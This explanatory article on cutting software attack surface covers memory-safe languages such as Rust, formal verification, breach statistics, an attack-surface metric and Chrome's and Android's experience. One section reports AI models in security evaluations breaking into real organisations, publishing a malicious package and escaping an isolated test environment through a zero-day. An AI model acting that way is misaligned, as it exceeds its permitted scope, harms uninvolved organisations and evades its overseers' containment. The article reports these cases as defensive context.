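# Reducing attack surface by design with memory-safe code and verified components

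## Why defenders try to remove whole classes of vulnerability

Reducing attack surface by design means building software so that certain kinds of flaw cannot occur in it and attackers can reach less of it. Developers more often release software, monitor it in use and repair flaws as people find them. The approach relies mainly on two techniques. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a large family of errors in how programs use memory. Formal verification goes further by using a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Both techniques are older than today's AI, but they have drawn new interest because AI systems can now attack software at a scale that human attackers could not manage, and can also help to rewrite it.

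A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can send input to a system, call it or change its state. The definition in the US government's NIST glossary also includes points where an attacker can extract data. An ordinary company's attack surface includes its website, its mail server, its remote-access service for staff, and every program that opens files from outside.

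Defenders have to protect every possible opening, while an attacker needs only one. The work this imbalance creates can be called the coverage burden. Until recently, the labour an attack required limited this burden, because breaking into an obscure system took skilled people a long time and was seldom worth it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents remove this limit because they can work through the many niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore.

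Reports from late 2026 support some of this. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against PaperCut, a print-management product, in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits. The first break-in came in under four hours, and the agents compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes a campaign that compromised eleven organisations in 26 seconds. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents succeeded in four of five confirmed attacks there. The Swiss national cybersecurity agency warned that such agents run many attacks in parallel and switch methods when defences respond.

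There is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that it makes them more frequent. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* left open how far AI had raised the number of attacks, since better detection could explain part of the increase. But attackers who work quickly and on many targets at once make it harder for defenders to cover every weakness, and a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would do both. It could run many copies of itself and try every exposed system in the time a human team needs to study one.

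### A missing check in C

A vulnerability class is a group of flaws with the same kind of cause. Memory-safety errors are the most important class here. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer.

Gaynor, in *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering*, explains the problem with a to-do list of ten items and a request for the eleventh. In C, the code that stores an item might look like this:

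```c
char *tasks[10];                 /* ten places, numbered 0 to 9 */

void set_task(int n, char *text) {
    tasks[n] = text;             /* no check that n is from 0 to 9 */
}
```

If `n` comes from a message over the network, the sender chooses it. The function works correctly when `n` is 3, but when `n` is 10 it typically writes into whatever the program keeps in memory just after the list. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in five countries, states that errors of this class may let an attacker read private data, corrupt data, or run code of the attacker's choosing. An attacker who can run code may gain control of the account the program runs under.

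Adding one line that returns early when `n` is out of range fixes this function. But large programs contain a great many such places, and a check can be present and still fail. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case in the Edge browser where the check was correct when it ran, but a later step could change the length of the text and cause the program to write out of bounds. Experienced programmers also make these mistakes. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented a slide showing a memory-safety vulnerability that he had introduced into the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2016 (Miller, 2020).

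The same function in Rust, a memory-safe language for systems work, needs no explicit check:

```rust
fn set_task(tasks: &mut [String; 10], n: usize, text: String) {
    tasks[n] = text;             // the program halts here if n is over 9
}
```

The type `usize` cannot hold a negative number, and the compiler adds a check that `n` is less than the length of the list. If a request asks for place 10, the program stops with an error before it writes anything. An attacker may still be able to crash the service this way, but the neighbouring memory stays intact.

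Another memory error is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could do this. Java and Go prevent it with a garbage collector, a part of the running program that frees memory only when nothing refers to it. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* lists C#, Swift, Python and JavaScript as memory-safe too.

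Rust's protection has gaps. Programmers can mark parts of a program "unsafe" and take responsibility for memory safety there themselves, and Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, notes that nearly all memory errors in Rust need that keyword somewhere. The keyword can be far from the code at fault. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes flaws that an AI scanning system found in the unsafe code beneath Rust's own standard library, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. These findings make it too strong to say that memory errors "cannot occur" in Rust as people use it. They also show that the remaining risk is in marked code that reviewers can search for, whereas C programs have no such marks.

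### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors. The figure comes from a talk Miller gave in February 2019 at BlueHat IL, a security conference in Israel. According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Miller had sorted the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched over the previous 12 years by root cause, and about 70% came from memory-safety errors. That July, Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) stated the figure in its best-known form, as a share of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws) each year. The share had barely moved in more than a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis.

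In *Memory safety*, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, separately reports that around 70% of its high-severity security bugs are mistakes with C and C++ pointers, and that half of those are use-after-free bugs. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* later gathered these counts with several others. The count for Apple's phones comes from langui.sh's *Memory Unsafety in Apple's Operating Systems* (2019), which is based on the security notes for each release.

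| Codebase | What the count covers | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | CVEs from 2006 to 2018 (CISA) | about 70% |
| Chromium | 912 high or critical bugs since 2015 in the stable version (Chromium) | about 70% |
| iOS 12 | 261 CVEs that Apple fixed (langui.sh) | 66.3% |
| macOS Mojave | 298 CVEs that Apple fixed (Gaynor) | 71.5% |
| Firefox's CSS component | bugs that Rust would have made impossible (Gaynor) | 73.9% |
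| Linux kernel in Ubuntu | CVEs behind six months of security updates (Gaynor) | 65% |

The figures agree less closely than the round number suggests, though the agreement is still striking given that different companies wrote this software at different times. Miller's slides put Chrome at about 60% and Android at about 90%, while Gaynor gives 90% only for Android's Bluetooth and media components. Android's *Memory safety* page attributes over 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities in the whole system to memory-safety bugs. That share has since fallen as Android's developers moved new code to memory-safe languages.

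All of these are operating systems, browsers or parts of them. Gaynor limits the claim to codebases of millions of lines in a memory-unsafe language, so it does not cover a web shop in Python or a payroll system in Java. Herb Sutter, a leader in C++ standardisation, argues in an article for the programmers' association ACCU that the figure is misleading because most weaknesses on a well-known 2023 list of the most dangerous had nothing to do with language safety.

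Other flaws probably would not replace the memory errors that a change of language removes. Gaynor argues that errors possible in any language, such as letting a user's text alter a database query, should stay about as common as before. Some flaws occur mainly in memory-safe languages, such as carelessly rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. Gaynor found perhaps a dozen of these in Android's whole history, fewer than the memory errors Android had to fix in a typical month. This is a rough count from one system, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion would probably hold even if the count were far off.

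Memory errors may also account for a different share of break-ins than of flaws. Miller's slides show that most vulnerabilities in Microsoft's systems software were never known to have been exploited, and that many attackers had turned to phishing and other ways of tricking people. The British cybersecurity agency's account of the 2026 wave of AI-assisted attacks, which The Hacker News summarises, lists passwords and keys left in code repositories, missing authentication and misconfigured infrastructure. Rewriting a program in Rust fixes none of these problems. However, CISA cites an analysis by Google's Project Zero team in which memory-safety errors made up 67% of the zero-day vulnerabilities of 2021, the ones attackers used before a patch existed. Memory errors seem to matter most when the attacker is capable and the target has already fixed the weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

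### Four ways to respond

Defenders can remove memory-safety vulnerabilities as a class by writing new code in memory-safe languages, translating old code, or deleting code nobody needs. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) explains that many bugs share a root cause, so one change may remove a large part of them together. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for this class. The obstacle is the amount of C already in use. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024) proposes translating it into Rust, largely by machine, in a programme called TRACTOR.

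Defenders can use formal verification to prove that a component meets its specification. This can rule out logic errors as well as memory errors, provided the specification forbids them. The proof relies on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the hardware.

Defenders can find flaws and patch them. They find flaws through code review, analysis tools and fuzzing (running a program on a large number of generated inputs to see what breaks). Each patch then has to reach every installation, and Kinchlow points out that a finished patch can wait in a queue until the next maintenance window.

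Cosandal and colleagues built a mathematical model of this race. New vulnerabilities arise at rate γ. The defender discovers each one at rate δ and can patch at rate μ, while the group of attackers working on an unpatched flaw grows at rate κ. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ.

The defender's discovery rate and spare patching capacity must therefore each exceed the attackers' growth rate. If either falls behind, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time drive the average to infinity. In the paper's worked example, this happens even though AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, because attacker growth overtakes discovery. The jump to infinity depends on the assumption that attackers' interest in a flaw keeps generating more interest. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the expected number stays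 finite. In both versions, removing flaws by design would lower γ, which frees patching capacity, but would not speed the discovery of the flaws that remain.

Finally, defenders can monitor running systems for signs of attack so that people or software can respond. Monitoring can catch a stolen password as well as a memory error, but Italy's incident response team observed in the same Hacker News article that each individual action of an AI agent looks like normal traffic.

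### What a partial measure buys

A small calculation shows how the coverage burden responds to partial success. The numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that flaws in different components occur independently. Suppose an organisation exposes *n* components, and each has a probability *p* of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one is open to attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 1,000 components and a probability of 0.5% each, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

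| Measure | Components | Chance of a flaw in each | Expected open components | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99% |
| Cut each chance by 70% | 1,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 | 78% |
| Cut each chance by 99% | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Reduce to 100 components | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Cut by 70% and reduce to 100 | 100 | 0.15% | 0.15 | 14% |

The 70% cut represents the case in which every component is a large C program of the kind in Gaynor's list and its owners remove all memory-safety errors. That would be a great engineering success, but an attacker who can try every component would still find an open one about four times in five. To bring that chance below one half, the defender needs a cut of about 86%, and to bring it below a tenth, about 98%. When *p* is small, the attacker's chance depends almost entirely on the product of *n* and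 *p*, the expected number of open components, and it falls steeply only once that product is well below one. Taking nine in ten components off the network therefore helps as much as making every component ten times safer, and often costs less.

A partial measure helps more than the last column suggests, because going from five openings to one and a half makes the attacker search longer and leaves the defender fewer flaws to find and patch. A component's position also matters. If all 1,000 components sat behind a single further barrier, itself with a 0.5% chance of a flaw, an attacker would need both an open component and a broken barrier. The chance of that is about 0.5%, even if nobody improves the 1,000 components. This is why defenders put so much effort into a few components, such as a kernel that keeps programs apart.

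The formula's weakest assumption is that flaws in different components are independent. Real systems share libraries and operating systems, so one flaw can make hundreds of components exploitable on the same day. This sharing usually makes the chance that at least one component is exploitable lower than the formula implies, but it makes the damage much greater when one is. It also means that removing a vulnerability class from one widely used library improves every system that installs the new version.

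## Finding the ways in and deciding which to close first

Components differ in how easily attackers can reach them and how much damage a break-in would do, so a defender who cannot rebuild everything has to choose which ones to rebuild. That choice depends on how attackers usually get into organisations and which openings the defender's own systems have.

### How attackers get in

Security firms call an attacker's first step into a network "initial access". Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding staff errors and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. For the first time in the report's 19-year history, credential abuse, such as logging in with a stolen password, was not the most common way in, according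 to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). AI probably did not cause the change, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a similar figure for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business: 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. But SecurityWeek gives a separate breakdown of Mandiant's cloud cases, of which only 6% began that way.

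| First step | Verizon | Mandiant, all intrusions | Mandiant, cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon includes text messages) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Deception in a live conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | – | 16% |
| An earlier break-in by someone else | – | 10% | – |
| Compromise of a supplier | – | – | 17% |
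| Insider | – | – | 14% |

A dash means the category is missing from the published summary, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The ranking also depends on whose cases a firm sees. Cisco Talos (2026), another incident-response team, found that over a third of its cases in the first quarter of 2026 began with phishing, counting only cases where it could tell how the attacker got in.

Counting only the first step of each breach understates the role of passwords. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than they used any other route. Verizon attributes part of the fall in credential abuse as a first step to a new category for live deception. Without that category, credential abuse would have been the first step in 16% of breaches. Counting first steps can also understate the role of software flaws, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may then use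 a flaw in the operating system to gain more control.

### Which flaws attackers exploit

CISA adds a flaw to its public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities only after confirming that attackers have used it. Aviatrix (2026), a cloud security company, counted 1,612 entries on 5 June. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, ranks the types of weakness behind the catalogue's entries. Three of the ten in its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025) are memory-safety errors, and three are forms of injection, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command. Two others concern access control, one concerns file handling, and one concerns the control of resources.

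CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is a better guide to priorities than a list of common flaws. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send an unintended request, ranks third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and missing authorisation ranks fourth. Yet none of the vulnerabilities MITRE counted under either heading appears in CISA's catalogue.

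In August 2026 CISA published a review of two years of this data. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of catalogue entries belong to weakness types that have been on MITRE's most-dangerous list nearly every year since 2019. Most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws.

Accounts of the review differ on how much memory safety matters. Gale (2026), in *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*, lists six weaknesses that CISA calls the core drivers of compromise:

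- SQL injection, where an attacker's text alters a database query
- improper input validation
- path traversal, which gives access to files outside the intended folder
- command injection
- code injection
- missing authentication for a critical function

None of these is specifically a memory error. But CISA's own summary, reprinted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, names memory-safety and input-validation flaws as the most reliable entry points. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, reports that memory errors make up a larger share of exploited flaws than of flaws in general. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since "improper input validation" can include a missing bounds check like the one in the to-do list.

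The catalogue is also incomplete. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, counted 884 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation in 2025, according to Gale, while CISA added 245 to the catalogue that year.

Memory errors therefore seem to be a substantial minority of the flaws attackers exploit, well below the 70% that Microsoft and Chromium found among flaws in their own products. The catalogue covers many business and web applications, where other kinds of error are more common. Particle.news' *M‑Trends 2026 Finds 22‑Second Handoffs, Exploit‑Led Breaches and a Vishing Spike* (2026) lists the three flaws that attackers in Mandiant's cases most often used to get in. They were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, and none was a memory error.

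In Verizon's data, 31% of first steps used a vulnerability, so even perfect software would have blocked only those. If memory errors made up three-tenths of these exploits, matching their share of MITRE's ten types of flaw, they would account for about 9% of all first steps. The true share could be quite different from this rough estimate, because MITRE's list ranks types of flaw and does not count break-ins.

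### What safer code leaves open

The routes differ in whether a memory-safe language or a proof can close them.

| Route | Memory-safe language | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Closes it, apart from errors in unsafe code | Closes it in the code the proof covers |
| Injection and path traversal | Leaves it open | Can close it if the specification forbids it |
| Missing login or permission check | Leaves it open | Can close it if the specification states who may do what |
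| Stolen credentials | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Deception of staff | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Misconfiguration | Leaves it open | Usually leaves it open |
| Malicious dependency | Leaves it open | Leaves it open unless the proof covers the dependency |

The routes in the second row can usually be closed with less work than a proof takes. For example, a database library that accepts the query and the user's text as separate arguments prevents SQL injection wherever programmers pass them separately, in C as well as in Java.

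Even if a login program is proved to admit only people with a valid password, it will still admit an attacker who has stolen one. It will also admit an attacker who has talked a help-desk worker into resetting an account. Verizon found a human element in 62% of breaches.

Misconfiguration means sound software runs with unsafe settings, such as an administration page open to the internet. A proof assumes particular settings, so its guarantee may lapse when an operator changes them. Misconfigurations can also last a long time. In Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud accounts, fixing half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions took almost eight months.

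A malicious dependency is a library containing deliberately harmful code. Rust's compiler checks how the library uses memory, but it cannot determine whether the author meant it to steal passwords. Third parties, including software suppliers and service providers, were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied.

Design can still address some of these routes. A login that needs a physical key instead of a password leaves a phisher with much less to steal, and a product that ships with safe settings gives operators fewer chances to choose unsafe ones. These remedies belong in a plan to reduce attack surface, although they have little to do with programming languages.

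### How AI agents entered real systems

Several break-ins during security tests in 2026 give a small sample of the routes AI agents take. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four of them in September. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

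Anthropic had described the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation through exposed credentials and SQL injection.

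Anthropic also lists weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) that required no login. The models used no complex vulnerabilities. A memory-safe language would have fixed none of these weaknesses. Proofs could in principle have covered the SQL injection and the missing login checks.

OpenAI's models took a harder route in the incident that prompted Anthropic's search. They escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Beardslee's *Episode II* reports that Hugging Face traced the intrusion to code injection through an untrusted dataset, followed by credential theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security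 Institute had deliberately given it access.

AI attackers may still need memory errors. The Claude models found easy openings, so we can't tell much from their behaviour about what they would have tried if those had been closed, and OpenAI's models did exploit an unknown flaw when they were shut in. The incidents are also only a partial guide to how a misaligned AI would behave. Anthropic at first regarded its cases as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, but it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. An AI planning an attack for its own ends might choose its route more carefully.

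### Measuring an attack surface

A defender also has to find the openings in a particular system. The *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends reading the design documents and source code from an attacker's perspective and marking each point where data enters or leaves. In a large system, counting the points by type is enough, and the counts make it easy to notice when a new version adds many more.

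A plain count gives a public login page the same weight as a tool that only administrators can open. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, developed a metric that corrects for this. It covers three sets of resources:

- *M*, the entry and exit points: functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out
- *C*, the channels: connections such as network sockets
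- *I*, the untrusted data items: stored items, such as files, that the program reads or writes and that an attacker could also use

Each resource counts in proportion to the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it. The attack surface is then three sums:

⟨ Σ damage(*m*)/effort(*m*), Σ damage(*c*)/effort(*c*), Σ damage(*i*)/effort(*i*) ⟩

where *m*, *c* and *i* run over the members of *M*, *C* and *I*. For a function, damage depends on the privileges it runs with, because an attacker who takes it over gains the same privileges. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker needs before calling it.

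Manadhata and colleagues applied the metric to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two file-transfer servers with fewer than 30,000 lines of C each. They assigned a damage value of 5 to functions running as root, the account with full control of the machine, 4 to those running as ProFTPD's own service account, and 3 to those running as an ordinary user. They set effort at 1 for functions open to anyone, including anonymous and guest users, 3 for those that need a login, and 5 for those that need root access.

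| Privilege of the code, and who can reach it | Weight | ProFTPD: points | ProFTPD: sum | Wu-FTPD: points | Wu-FTPD: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, anyone | 5/1 | 27 | 135.00 | 39 | 195.00 |
| Root, logged-in users | 5/3 | 25 | 41.67 | 11 | 18.33 |
| Root, root only | 5/5 | 16 | 16.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Service account, anyone | 4/1 | 29 | 116.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Service account, logged-in users | 4/3 | 10 | 13.33 | 0 | 0 |
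| Ordinary user, anyone | 3/1 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 165.00 |
| Ordinary user, logged-in users | 3/3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14.00 |
| Total | | 107 | 322.00 | 119 | 392.33 |

The paper reports a total of 312.99 for ProFTPD's functions, but its own counts give 322.00. Wu-FTPD's total is larger either way. Each server opens one network channel to anyone, which contributes 1.00. ProFTPD has the larger total for data items, at 18.90 compared with 17.60 for Wu-FTPD. The metric does not combine the three totals, and the user decides which matters most. An administrator worried about an attacker gaining root privileges would compare the function totals and choose ProFTPD.

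The table can also be used to estimate the effect of a change. If Wu-FTPD's developers made the 39 root functions that anyone can reach run with an ordinary user's privileges, each function's weight would fall from 5 to 3 and the total would drop by 78 to 314.33, slightly below ProFTPD's. In the row for ordinary-user code that anyone can reach, 41 of the 55 points come from guest accounts. Removing guest accounts would lower the total by another 123.

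Rewriting either server in Rust would leave its total much the same, because the metric doesn't measure how many flaws the code contains. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, therefore treat a smaller attack surface and better code as complementary. In the earlier coverage calculation, shrinking the attack surface mainly reduces the number of exposed components and the damage each can do, while improving the code reduces the chance of a flaw in each.

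The result depends on the numbers someone chooses for privilege and access levels. When Manadhata and colleagues widened the gaps between privilege levels to 17 and between access levels to 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, which reversed the ranking. Their measurement also left out functions that receive outside data indirectly, from other functions, and the metric ignores side channels, such as timing, that let an attacker infer secrets. The metric is safest for comparing versions of the same system, where most of these errors stay about the same.

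### Ranking the work

A defender can combine the evidence on attacks with the list of openings in five steps:

1. List the points where outside data enters. For each, record who can reach it and what privileges the code behind it has.
2. Record the language of that code and whether attackers have exploited similar flaws elsewhere, using CISA's catalogue in preference to a list of common flaws.
3. Pass the routes that no change of code will close to whoever manages accounts, settings and suppliers. These may deserve attention first.
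4. Rank the remaining code by possible damage and ease of access. Move a component up if many systems share it or if it is the barrier that protects others.
5. Starting at the top, choose the cheapest measure that deals with the route, then rank again.

Chrome's developers have a quick test for the fourth step, called the rule of two. A piece of code may process untrusted input, use an unsafe language or run with high privileges, but it should never do all three. According to Help Net Security, CISA cautions that many exploited vulnerabilities combine several weaknesses, so developers should prioritize the weaknesses that attackers use together.

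Deleting a feature is usually the way to reduce attack surface that takes the least work. It removes every flaw in that code, including logic errors that nobody has found, and leaves nothing to maintain. The usual obstacle is that a few customers still depend on the feature. Developers may then be able to switch it off by default, so that only those customers remain exposed.

The next step is to remove privileges, which leaves the flaw in place but limits what an attacker can do by exploiting it, as the change to Wu-FTPD's root functions shows. Isolation, for example in a sandbox, goes further because the attacker must find a second flaw to reach the rest of the system. Both measures limit the damage from kinds of error that a safer language would not prevent.

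If a memory-safe library that does the same job already exists, the developers can swap it in, and they only need to connect it and check that it behaves like the old one. Otherwise they have to write the replacement themselves. Rewriting a large C or C++ codebase can take years, so it makes sense to start with small components that read untrusted data.

Proof generally takes the most effort because it needs a formal specification. Manadhata and Wing point out that developers rarely write one, and that the assumptions behind it can change, so that behaviour once considered correct is later considered an error. The effort is easiest to justify for a small component that many others depend on for their safety.

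This order is only a guide. Replacing a small library may be easier than isolating it, and a feature with millions of users may be harder to delete than to rewrite.

### How Chrome replaced its font library

Google's work on fonts in Chrome shows how a team can turn to more laborious measures after easier ones have fallen short. Websites can supply their own fonts, so the browser has to process font files from anyone. On Android, ChromeOS and Linux, Chrome relied mainly on FreeType, a C library that dates from a time when malicious fonts were less likely. Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw (2025) explain in *Memory safety for web fonts* why the team replaced FreeType with Skrifa, a Rust library.

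Chrome could hardly drop support for web fonts, since so many sites use them. It already processed fonts in a sandbox and passed each file through a sanitiser first. The team also fuzzed the libraries involved, but font flaws still repeatedly reached users.

Fuzzing worked poorly because random changes to a font file seldom leave it valid enough to reach the deeper code. A font contains several tables that must be consistent with one another, and some hold small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. One high-severity flaw took more than ten months to find. Programmers kept introducing bugs with new features, even when they wrote the code defensively, and fuzzing also found errors in libraries that FreeType depended on.

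Dealing with the bugs that fuzzing found took at least a quarter of one engineer's time. That saving alone would hardly justify a new font library. The better reason to replace the old library was that fuzzing missed flaws in code that a very large number of people ran on untrusted files.

Skrifa had to draw letters the same way FreeType did, or users would notice the difference. The team wrote about 700 unit tests, each checking one small part of the code. They also wrote a tool called fauntlet that compares the output of the two libraries across batches of fonts and settings. Before adding Skrifa to Chrome, they compared the rendered text pixel by pixel. They then introduced Skrifa to users gradually.

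Skrifa still relies on some unsafe code. To read fonts quickly, it has to treat raw bytes from the file as structured data without copying them, which Rust's compiler couldn't check. The team left this to bytemuck, a widely used library written for the purpose, so that reviewers could audit the unsafe code in one place.

Continuous fuzzing of the new code began in June 2024 and had found 39 bugs by March 2025. These bugs could cause wrong shapes or controlled crashes, but none was critical for security. This supports the choice of Rust, although fuzzing may miss deep errors in Skrifa for the same reasons it missed them in FreeType. The compiler's checks are stronger evidence because they cover the safe code even where no test reaches it.

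This was a rewrite for Google, but other projects can now adopt Skrifa as an existing library, which should take much less work. As of March 2025, Chrome had not yet made the change for fonts installed with the operating system. Röttsches and colleagues planned to do that later, starting with Linux and ChromeOS. Doing web fonts first was sensible because any website can supply one, while an attacker would usually need some access to a computer to install a font on it.

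## Writing new code in a memory-safe language

Chrome's engineers replaced a library that already worked. Writing new code in a memory-safe language takes less work, and Android's developers have been doing this since about 2019. Their results are the best evidence so far that memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities in a very large system. Most of that evidence concerns Rust, which protects memory in an unusual way.

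### How Rust prevents memory errors

In C, the programmer decides when to free each piece of memory. Freeing it too early leads to a use-after-free, and freeing it twice can corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use. In Rust, the compiler determines when to free memory, using rules about which part of the program is responsible for each value.

Every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, for example at the end of a function, the compiler inserts the code that frees the value. Passing the value to another function moves ownership there, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Simple values such as numbers are exempt because the program copies them. With only one owner, nothing can free the value twice.

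Code often needs to use a value without taking it over, so it borrows the value through a reference. At any moment a value may have any number of references that can only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but never both. This program breaks the rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut tasks = vec![String::from("Buy milk")];
    let first = &tasks[0];                 // borrows from the list
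    tasks.push(String::from("Pay rent"));  // error: changes a borrowed list
    println!("{first}");                   // still needs the borrow
}
```

Unlike the ten-place list shown earlier, this list can grow. When it runs out of room, `push` moves the items to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. `first` would then point to freed memory, and the last line would read it. A C compiler would typically accept the equivalent program, which might run for years before the list had to move while `first` was still in use. Rust's compiler rejects the Rust version. If the `println!` line comes before the `push`, the compiler accepts the program, because nothing uses `first` afterwards.

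A reference's lifetime is the part of a program during which it must stay valid. The compiler works out most lifetimes, but when a function takes several references and returns one, the programmer may have to state which of them the result depends on. The compiler then rejects any program in which a reference could outlast the value it points to.

All these checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. The bounds checks described earlier have to happen while it runs, because the compiler usually can't determine in advance which list item a user will ask for.

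Java and Go need no borrowing rules. The equivalent program is legal in both because the garbage collector keeps the old memory for as long as `first` refers to it. But the collector uses processor time and extra memory, and can delay the program at inconvenient times. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) explains that an operating system needs the low-level control and predictability of C, C++ or Rust, and that Java and Kotlin complement these languages but can't replace them. For an ordinary web service, a garbage-collected language is often the easier way to get memory safety.

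Rust makes the programmer do more of the work. Sarnacki (2026) notes in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that the compiler sometimes rejects safe programs. A common example is a list in which each item refers to both its neighbours, since no item has an obvious single owner. Programmers can restructure such code, use a library that handles the problem, or write an unsafe block.

### What happened in Android

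Android's developers kept most of the old C and C++, changing it only to fix bugs, and moved new development towards Java, Kotlin and Rust. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep puts the share for 2025 below 20%. That figure covers changes to the Android platform by Google and by outside open-source projects.

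The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common. There were 27 by September 2024, and Google projected 36 for the whole year. The number had risen slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many vulnerability reports.

Vander Stoep also compared Rust with C and C++ directly:

| Measure | Result for Rust |
|---|---|
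| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, compared with about 1,000 in C and C++ |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Time in code review | about 25% less than C++ |
| Revisions to a change of similar size | about 20% fewer than C++ |

Developers roll back a change when it causes an unexpected problem. The last three rows cover changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write in both languages. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size. Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks matter because security measures usually slow developers down.

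The density of 0.2 comes from a single flaw in about five million lines. The flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for decoding images, where unsafe code could write past the end of a block of memory. Developers found and fixed it before any public release. Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unexploitable because it surrounds large blocks with areas the program can't write to. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silent corruption. Unclear crash reports slowed the diagnosis, and Google has since corrected them. Some phone makers don't use Scudo, so the same mistake could have been more serious on their devices.

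One flaw is a small sample, so the true rate could be higher. The usual 95% range for the expected count extends to about 5.6 flaws in five million lines, or 1.1 per million, which is still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

### Could something else explain the results?

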